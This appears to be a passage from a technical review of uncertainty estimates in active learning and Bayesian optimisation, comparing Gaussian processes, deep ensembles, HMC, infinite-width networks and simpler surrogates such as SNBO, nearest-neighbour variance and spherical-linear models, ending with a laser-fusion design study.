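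Recognising the missing tasks was also easy. Keller and colleagues tried a reference score that only counted the demonstrations the model had seen of each task. This count predicted task success at least as well as any of the uncertainty scores, with a rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the best GP score and 0.75 for VFD. They did not test it as a query rule. A count may be enough to guide the early requests if a list of tasks already exists, but an uncertainty score is more useful when nobody has divided the inputs into tasks in advance.

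Finding the difficult situations within a task was much harder. After ten rounds of random requests, the best score, the GP on action features, separated failures from successes within a task with an AUROC of only 0.61. VFD reached 0.55. Chance also limited how well any score could do, because 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts at the same starting situation.

Keller and colleagues did nothing during training to prevent feature collapse, but their results suggest it was not severe for these tasks. The model started from a large pretrained vision-language network, which probably helped, as pretraining did in Pearce and colleagues' image tests.

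### Preferences between answers

Developers who train language models on human feedback also have to decide which labels to collect. Each label is a person's choice between two answers to the same prompt. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answers people prefer.

In 2024 Dwaracherla and colleagues tested query rules for this problem, using a simulator in place of people. In their best method, they added an epinet to the reward model to estimate its uncertainty. For each prompt they sampled two plausible reward functions, found the answer that scored highest under each, and had the simulator pick the better of the two answers. This method reached high performance with far fewer comparisons than simpler methods needed, and both the uncertainty estimate and the query rule contributed to the improvement.

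The method relies on disagreement among the reward functions. If the epinet is overconfident about an unusual kind of answer and wrongly rates an excellent example as poor, that example may never enter a comparison. The simulator may also have been more consistent than real people, who disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier choices. With human labels, the epinet would have to distinguish this inconsistency from uncertainty due to limited data.

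## What experiments in Bayesian optimisation and bandits show

Researchers usually compare surrogates for Bayesian optimisation by the best value each one finds within a fixed number of evaluations. This is a harder test than most active-learning experiments, because a run often begins with only ten or twenty observations, and the surrogate's errors affect which points it observes next. The results are also harder to interpret, because a surrogate with accurate predictions can succeed despite poor variance estimates, and a search that stays close to its best point hardly uses the variance away from the data.

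### Gaussian processes against six network surrogates

Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023) made the broadest comparison in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*. They tested a GP with a Matérn kernel against six surrogates based on neural networks: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a faster version of HMC that uses small batches of data, the linearised Laplace approximation, deep ensembles, deep kernel learning and the infinite-width network. The finite networks had three hidden layers of 128 units. They used expected improvement to choose queries for every surrogate and ran ten trials of each main experiment.

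No surrogate was best on every problem. On six standard test functions, HMC roughly matched the GP, but it did better on the ten-dimensional Ackley function, which has many local optima, and slightly worse on two others. Deep kernel learning matched the GP on two problems with two inputs but did poorly on Ackley. The faster version of HMC was unreliable, and the Laplace approximation did poorly on every single-objective test function.

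The six applied problems gave equally mixed results. The GP did best at adjusting 15 mobile-phone masts and at tuning the controller of a simulated lunar lander. Network surrogates did clearly better on a pest-control problem with 25 categorical choices. Among the approximations for finite networks, HMC generally found the best solutions.

Some of HMC's poor results were due to the choice of network. Li and colleagues tried 200 network designs on each of three problems. With the best design, HMC outperformed the GP on pest control, but not the infinite-width network, and its results on the phone-mast problem barely changed. Few users could run such a search, since testing each design took three full optimisation runs.

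The GP's kernel mattered less than Karvonen and Oates's case against the Gaussian kernel might suggest. The Matérn kernel did better than the Gaussian on Ackley, pest control and the phone masts, but the two performed about equally well on many other problems. The GP and the infinite-width network were by far the fastest. One trial on a two-dimensional function took 2.6 seconds with the GP, 4.0 with the infinite-width network, 190 with the ensemble and 214 with HMC. These differences hardly matter if each evaluation takes hours.

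### Why ensembles did poorly with few observations

Deep ensembles often stopped improving well below the best values that other surrogates found. Li and colleagues traced this to a lack of disagreement among the networks. When they trained ensembles on fewer points, the networks' weights were more alike and the reported uncertainty could fall, although it should rise with less data. Their explanation is that training on a small data set reaches fewer distinct solutions, so different random starts lead to similar functions.

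The training method may have added to the problem. Li and colleagues trained each ensemble member to the most probable weights under a prior centred on zero, which amounts to weight decay. This can remove differences between members in weights that the data do not determine, though they did not test this effect separately. Adding members made little difference on many of the test problems.

Ensembles and the other finite networks did much better in an experiment with more data, where the task was to maximise a function of 200 variables, starting from 2,000 observations and adding 1,000 more. However, standard Bayesian optimisation benchmarks rarely exceed about 600 evaluations, so most are too short to show this improvement.

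### High dimensions and the choice of baseline

The infinite-width network most clearly outperformed the other models on high-dimensional problems. Li and colleagues tested it on random polynomials, functions drawn from random neural networks, and the task of setting more than 6,000 weights of a small image classifier so that it imitated a larger one. The infinite-width network found the best values, and the GP generally found the worst. They attribute this to the network's kernel, which depends on more than the distance between inputs and has no settings to fit from scarce data.

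Two features of the comparison favoured the network. The test functions were drawn from neural networks, which suits a kernel derived from neural networks. The GP also used a prior with an average lengthscale of 0.5 in every dimension, which is too short for a problem with hundreds of dimensions. Hvarfner and colleagues did not publish their correction for this until 2024.

The GP seems to have fitted badly. Li and colleagues computed the log marginal likelihood of 1,000 random points from a network function with 800 inputs, and it was −63,123 for the GP and −2,869 for the infinite-width network. If the outputs had a variance of 1, as elsewhere in the study, a model that treated every value as independent noise would score about −1,420, which is better than both models and far better than the GP. This suggests unsuitable settings as much as a weakness of GPs in general.

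*Scalable Neural Network-based Blackbox Optimization* (Koratikere and Leifsson, 2025) repeated the comparison with a GP whose lengthscales grew with the dimension. Both the GP and the infinite-width network used the logarithm of expected improvement. The GP had the better median result on the Ackley and Rastrigin functions in 10, 25 and 50 dimensions, while the network did better on the Levy function in all three. In 50 dimensions, the median final values (lower is better) were 4.7 for the GP and 7.0 for the network on Ackley, and 9.5 for the GP and 6.5 for the network on Levy. The network's lead in high dimensions therefore depends on both the problem and the GP's settings.

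### Joining one model's mean to another's uncertainty

A search result does not show whether the surrogate's mean or its variance was responsible, so Li and colleagues built hybrid surrogates that take the mean from one model and the uncertainty from another (Appendix D.2). They paired the GP with HMC and then with the infinite-width network, and compared the hybrids with the original models.

A small calculation shows how much swapping between a network and a GP can change. Suppose the best value so far is 1.0. At some input, the network predicts 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the GP predicts 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

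| Mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 0.6 | Network, 0.1 | 0.0000007 |
| GP, 0.4 | GP, 0.5 | 0.028 |
| Network, 0.6 | GP, 0.5 | 0.060 |
| GP, 0.4 | Network, 0.1 | practically 0 |

If the network has the more accurate mean but its standard deviation is too small, the hybrid in the third row is the best guide.

In the higher-dimensional experiments with HMC, the hybrid with HMC's mean and the GP's uncertainty did best, beating both original models. In lower dimensions, the GP worked well only with both its own mean and its own uncertainty, and HMC improved little when given either from the GP. A hybrid with the infinite-width network's mean and the GP's uncertainty outperformed the plain GP on a varied set of problems. Li and colleagues conclude that HMC and infinite-width networks often have better means, while GPs have better uncertainty. On the task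 with more than 6,000 weights, however, the infinite-width network had both a better mean and better uncertainty than the GP.

"Better" uncertainty here means uncertainty that led to better queries, whether or not it was accurate. With short lengthscales in many dimensions, a GP's variance is nearly the same everywhere away from its data, and expected improvement with a constant standard deviation ranks inputs purely by their mean. The high-dimensional hybrid may therefore have succeeded because the GP's variance stopped the network's variance from interfering with the choice of queries, rather than because it located regions without data. A hybrid with a constant standard deviation would have tested this, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

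### The Laplace approximation and bandits

In 2023, the same year that Li and colleagues reported poor results for the Laplace approximation, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues reported strong performance for its linearised version in Bayesian optimisation. They also warned of pitfalls, including a possible problem when the search space is unbounded. They used a smaller network than Li and colleagues, with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. When Li and colleagues repeated their own experiments with that network, the Laplace approximation improved slightly, especially on the applied problems. The ranking of the surrogates stayed mostly the same, and HMC still often beat the other approximations.

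Earlier work on bandits had suggested that good results on fixed data sets might not carry over. In 2018 Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek compared approximate Bayesian neural networks in Thompson sampling on contextual bandits, in which the algorithm sees some information about the situation before each choice. Many methods that had done well in ordinary supervised learning did worse there, partly because bandit data arrive continually and some uncertainty estimates converge too slowly to keep up. Bayesian linear regression on a network's last layer did comparatively well, partly because it can be updated exactly without further training. It did so even though its features can leave out some uncertainty, so a quick update can matter more than a complete posterior.

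Later work on neural bandits, which Li and colleagues cite, used the neural tangent kernel for exploration. This kernel is closely related to the linearised Laplace approximation, whose covariance comes from the same gradients of the network's output. Li and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Dai and colleagues in which deep ensembles explored poorly, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' own results.

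### Search without modelled uncertainty

Koratikere and Leifsson's method, SNBO, trains a single network and uses only its predictions, with no estimate of variance. It creates thousands of candidates by changing a few coordinates of the best point found so far, selects a widely spaced subset, and evaluates the candidate in that subset with the best prediction. The range of the changes doubles after three successive improvements and halves after a run of failures. When the range becomes very small, the search restarts elsewhere.

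The comparison included three other methods besides the infinite-width network. A GP with scaled lengthscales searched the whole domain. TuRBO also uses a GP, but searches only a trust region, a box around the best point that grows after successes and shrinks after failures. DYCORS also searches locally, using a radial basis function model without uncertainty estimates. The table gives the median final value over ten runs. The minimum of each function is zero.

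| Function and dimensions | GP | TuRBO | DYCORS | SNBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley, 10 | 2.83 | 1.86 | 1.84 | 0.0007 |
| Ackley, 50 | 4.66 | 4.96 | 3.03 | 0.23 |
| Rastrigin, 10 | 39.9 | 24.4 | 41.3 | 7.1 |
| Rastrigin, 50 | 429.8 | 174.6 | 226.7 | 4.5 |
| Levy, 10 | 1.02 | 1.30 | 2.51 | 0.56 |
| Levy, 50 | 9.49 | 9.63 | 9.52 | 0.91 |

These differences are large, but the test functions suit SNBO. When it spaces out its candidates, it also favours those far from the boundary, and all three functions have their minimum at or near the centre of the domain. The method would not have this advantage on problems like the 124-variable car design, whose best solutions have most variables at the edge of their range. Koratikere and Leifsson also tested a rover's path and a simulated running robot, with about 100 variables each. They report that, across all their problems, SNBO usually beat the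 best competitor with 40–60% fewer evaluations.

SNBO's exploration does not depend on where data are missing, because its spacing rule measures candidates' distances from each other and from the boundary, but not from earlier observations. An overconfident network therefore cannot suppress exploration, but only a chance restart can direct the search towards a large unexplored region.

Zim and Holeňa (2026), in *Artificial Neural Networks as Surrogate Models in Black Box Optimization*, check a surrogate model's accuracy directly instead of relying on its reported uncertainty. They add an ensemble of five networks to CMA-ES, an algorithm that draws a population of points from a Gaussian, ranks them and moves the Gaussian towards the best. The algorithm can rank points by the ensemble's average prediction instead of by real evaluations. It also computes the ensemble's variance, but does not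 use it to choose which points to evaluate.

The algorithm compares the ensemble's ranking with the true ranking each time it evaluates a whole population. If Kendall's rank correlation between them is at least 0.75, the algorithm uses predictions alone for the next four populations. If the correlation is below 0.45, it uses real evaluations for the next population, so an ensemble that is confident but wrong soon loses its influence. The check only covers the region where the Gaussian currently lies, so it cannot reveal a better region elsewhere.

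### Uncertainty from the distance to neighbours

Bafna, Jadhav and Sweet (2025), in *Taking the GP Out of the Loop*, keep a variance but compute it from distances alone. Their surrogate treats each of the ten nearest observations as a separate estimate of the function value at x. An observation at distance dᵢ has variance s₀² + c dᵢ², where s₀² is the noise variance and c sets how quickly uncertainty grows. The prediction is an average of the ten observed values that gives more weight to those with less variance, and its epistemic variance is

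v(x) = 1 / Σᵢ 1/(s₀² + c dᵢ²)

With only two noiseless observations, at distances 1 and 2 from x, and c = 1, the variance is 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. The variance rises without limit as x moves away from the data, and new points can reduce it only if they are among the nearest neighbours of x, so variance starvation is impossible.

The formula ignores how the neighbours are arranged. If ten noiseless observations are all at distance 3 from x, the variance is 0.9 whether they surround x or lie close together on one side. A GP would usually be more certain when they surround x, because ten observations at almost the same place provide little more information than one.

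Bafna and colleagues use this surrogate in TuRBO in place of the GP. For problems without noise, their algorithm discards a candidate if another has both a higher mean and a higher standard deviation, then picks one of the remaining candidates at random. Multiplying all the standard deviations by the same factor does not change which candidates remain, so the method does not need to fit c.

In the earlier example with candidates A and B, expected improvement practically never chose B when the model was overconfident there. This rule would keep both, because A has the higher mean and B the higher standard deviation, and choose between them with equal probability. If B also had the lower standard deviation, the rule would discard it. The rule can therefore work when the standard deviations are the wrong size, but not when they rank the candidates wrongly.

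In tests on four simulated control tasks and a 180-variable statistical problem, the modified algorithm found solutions about as good as the original TuRBO's and took between a ninth and a 150th as long to choose its queries. For a hopping robot with 50,000 evaluations, choosing the queries took a total of 41 seconds instead of 5,532.

Bafna and colleagues also tested a version without a surrogate, which picked random candidates from TuRBO's trust region. It performed well on noiseless problems, where repeated simulations give identical results, though it was rarely the best. It did worse on noisy problems. Much of the success on the noiseless problems therefore comes from restricting candidates to the trust region, before any model scores them.

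### Linear surrogates in high dimensions

Linear regression is an even simpler surrogate, and Doumont and colleagues presented its surprisingly good results at the AISTATS conference in May 2026. A plain linear model fails because its acquisition function is always highest on the boundary of the domain. In two of their tests it queried only corners. They avoid this by mapping each input onto a sphere before fitting the model:

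P(z) = (2z₁, …, 2z_D, ‖z‖² − 1) / (‖z‖² + 1)

Here z is the input divided by the lengthscales. Every P(z) has length 1, so the prediction and the variance can no longer grow indefinitely as the input moves outwards. For most points in high dimensions, ‖z‖ is close to 1, so the mapping changes them little and the model remains almost linear in the original inputs.

The linear surrogate did well whether much or little variance remained. The largest control problem had 6,392 variables and a budget of 1,000 evaluations, so the data left more than 80% of the directions in feature space undetermined. The molecular design tasks had 256 variables and 20,000 evaluations. If those observations were spread evenly over the 257 sphere coordinates, with a noise variance of 0.01 and a prior variance of 1, the average variance would fall to about 0.0001. The linear surrogate still clearly beat a method based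 on inducing points on these tasks.

Doumont and colleagues also tested how well the model predicts. When trained on 400 random points and tested on 100 others, it was usually less accurate than a GP with a Gaussian kernel. When trained on the first 400 queries of a search and tested on the next 100, the two were about equally accurate, possibly because the search moves through a small area where a linear function approximates the objective well. A plain linear model predicted those queries just as accurately but performs badly as a surrogate, so predictive accuracy alone does not explain success in optimisation. Polynomials up to degree five were rarely better than the linear version.

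*Acquisition for Spherical-Linear Bayesian Optimization on the Cube* (Wycoff, 2026) shows that Thompson sampling with this surrogate explores too much in high dimensions. A draw of the weights adds a random error to each one, and the length of the vector of errors grows roughly as √D, where D is the number of dimensions. Suppose the vector of mean weights has length 1 and each weight has an independent error with standard deviation 0.1. The error vector then has a length of about 0.8 in 60 dimensions and 8 in 6,392. In the larger problem, the sampled function's maximum depends little on what the model has learned.

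This happens even if the posterior is exact for the linear model. Wycoff proposes a modified sampling rule to correct the problem and reports results competitive with GP-based optimisation for the same number of evaluations.

### How much the variance matters in these searches

The simpler methods succeed mainly because they rarely depend on predictions far from their data. SNBO and both versions of TuRBO choose candidates around the best point, and the linear surrogate also searches locally in practice. A method can improve steadily within a small region if it ranks the candidates there reasonably well. Overconfidence in a distant region does no visible harm because the algorithm would not query that region.

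Better variance estimates would also help little in high dimensions. In 50 dimensions, a grid with only two points along each axis has about 10¹⁵ points, so after 1,000 evaluations even a well-calibrated model would be uncertain almost everywhere.

The benchmarks score a method by the best value it finds relative to its competitors, so the scores can't show when every method has missed a narrow peak. Good results on them show that a method can make local improvements without variance estimates that reflect its real uncertainty, but they are little evidence of whether it has found the global optimum.

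With few dimensions, an optimiser can realistically explore the whole domain, and the variance matters more. Li and colleagues give an example in which a function of one input varies much more near the centre than elsewhere. After 20 queries, the GP was stuck at a local optimum because it assumed the same variability everywhere, while HMC and the infinite-width network had found the global maximum.

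### A laser-fusion design

In *Automated simulation-based design via multi-fidelity active learning and optimisation*, Crilly, Moloney and colleagues (2025) dealt with an overconfident ensemble while searching for ways to compress a fuel capsule with lasers so that it would undergo fusion. Each design had eight parameters, five for the laser pulse and three for the capsule. A one-dimensional simulation, which assumes spherical symmetry, took about one core-hour, while a two-dimensional one, which includes the instabilities that can break the capsule apart, took about 200.

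Crilly and colleagues began with roughly 12,500 one-dimensional simulations spread evenly over the design space, of which 97% gave poor designs. A Gaussian process (GP) then guided about 1,000 more simulations towards the good designs. By this stage, training the GP on nearly all the data took longer than running a simulation. For the final optimisation, they therefore used both a GP trained on about 5,000 selected points and an ensemble of 25 neural networks trained on all the data. The two reached similar designs, and the ensemble found the best one after about ten new simulations.

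The ensemble was overconfident at first, since too few held-out results fell inside its intervals. Multiplying its uncertainty by about 3.5 brought the intervals close to perfect calibration. The paper describes this factor as applying to the standard deviation in one place and to the variance in another, which would increase the standard deviation only about 1.9 times.

Crilly and colleagues used random splits of the existing data to fit the constant that rescales the networks' disagreement. Like any single rescaling factor, it cannot correct the uncertainty estimate where all 25 networks make the same wrong prediction. In the two-dimensional simulations, random surface defects added noise to the results. A constant fitted to noisy results enlarges the disagreement to cover the noise, so some aleatoric uncertainty is treated as epistemic.

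The rule for choosing simulations during active learning also limited the effect of the variance. It accepted a random design if the computed probability of scoring above a threshold exceeded a random number between a chosen minimum and 1. In one dimension the minimum was 0.25, so a design could qualify with a predicted score up to 0.67 standard deviations below the threshold. In two dimensions the minimum was 0.5, so the predicted score had to be above the threshold. Greater uncertainty then made a design less likely to qualify, so rescaling the ensemble discouraged exploration at this stage. Crilly and colleagues chose this setting to exploit what the one-dimensional simulations had already shown.

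Crilly and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of each network to predict the two-dimensional results. About 128 further simulations and a short Bayesian optimisation then produced a sturdier design. In simulations scaled up to a much larger laser, heating from the fusion reactions multiplied this design's energy yield by 217, compared with 17 for the best design from the one-dimensional simulations. They did not repeat the search without rescaling the ensemble, so the contribution of the rescaling is unknown. The thousands of evenly spread simulations at the start probably did more than the rescaling to protect against missing a good region, because their placement did not depend on any model's uncertainty.
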